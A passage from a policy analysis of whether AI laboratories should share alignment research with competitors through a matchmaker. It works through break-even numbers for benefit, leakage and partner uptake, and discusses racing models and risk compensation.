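The proposed safeguard is to fund only projects that have a low correlation with capability, as measured by Ren and colleagues' method. That method compares tests across finished models, so it cannot yet assess a research project before it is done. The laboratories would also help run the matchmaker, so the people judging whether a project leaks could profit from a leak. Sharing itself might also be harmful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper resources for developers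 on safety depends on whether safety or performance grows faster with computing power.

The matchmaker could do little for US–Chinese partnerships at present, because export controls and investment rules make deals between the two countries very unlikely. The proposal acknowledges this and suggests matching laboratories where the rules allow it. The proposal's result on leakage still applies to any joint fund, including one that two developers set up without a matchmaker.

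### If the benefit is enormous

Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone may find it absurd to weigh legal fees against the benefits of safety. If A is 6,000 instead of 60 and nothing else changes, sharing 40% of the results breaks even at a q of less than 1%. Even at t = 0.2, a q of just over 1% is enough, so on these numbers the developer should share with almost anyone.

L would probably not stay at 20, however. If A is large because AI could cause a catastrophe, then helping a partner build more powerful systems sooner could bring about the same catastrophe. If L rises in proportion, to 2,000, the break-even q is about 0.34 at both t = 0.4 and t = 0.2. The objection is right that legal costs become negligible and that limits on transfer no longer rule out a worthwhile project. But the partner must still be more than one third likely to apply the results, and sharing with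 the wrong partner does much more harm. With full transfer and a q of 0.3, sharing loses 210, compared with 12 under the original numbers.

A is also easy to exaggerate, because it is the benefit of one project's results, not the value of preventing a catastrophe altogether. If a catastrophe would cost 60,000 and applying the results would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, A is 60.

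High stakes do not guarantee a high q either. In Tan's model, developers that fully understand the danger still race, because each expects the other to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. In either case, a partner is more likely to apply alignment research than to hold back, because applying the research lowers the risk and may not mean giving up its place in the race.

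A could even be negative. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) finds that making a technology safer can tempt countries to deploy more dangerous versions of it, much as a driver with better brakes might go faster. In their model, this is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who are willing to take the risk even at lower levels of safety. Developers could guard against it by sharing alignment results with a commitment on how to use them, such as the three-month testing rule. That would add to K, since somebody would have to check compliance and lawyers would have to deal with the antitrust risk.
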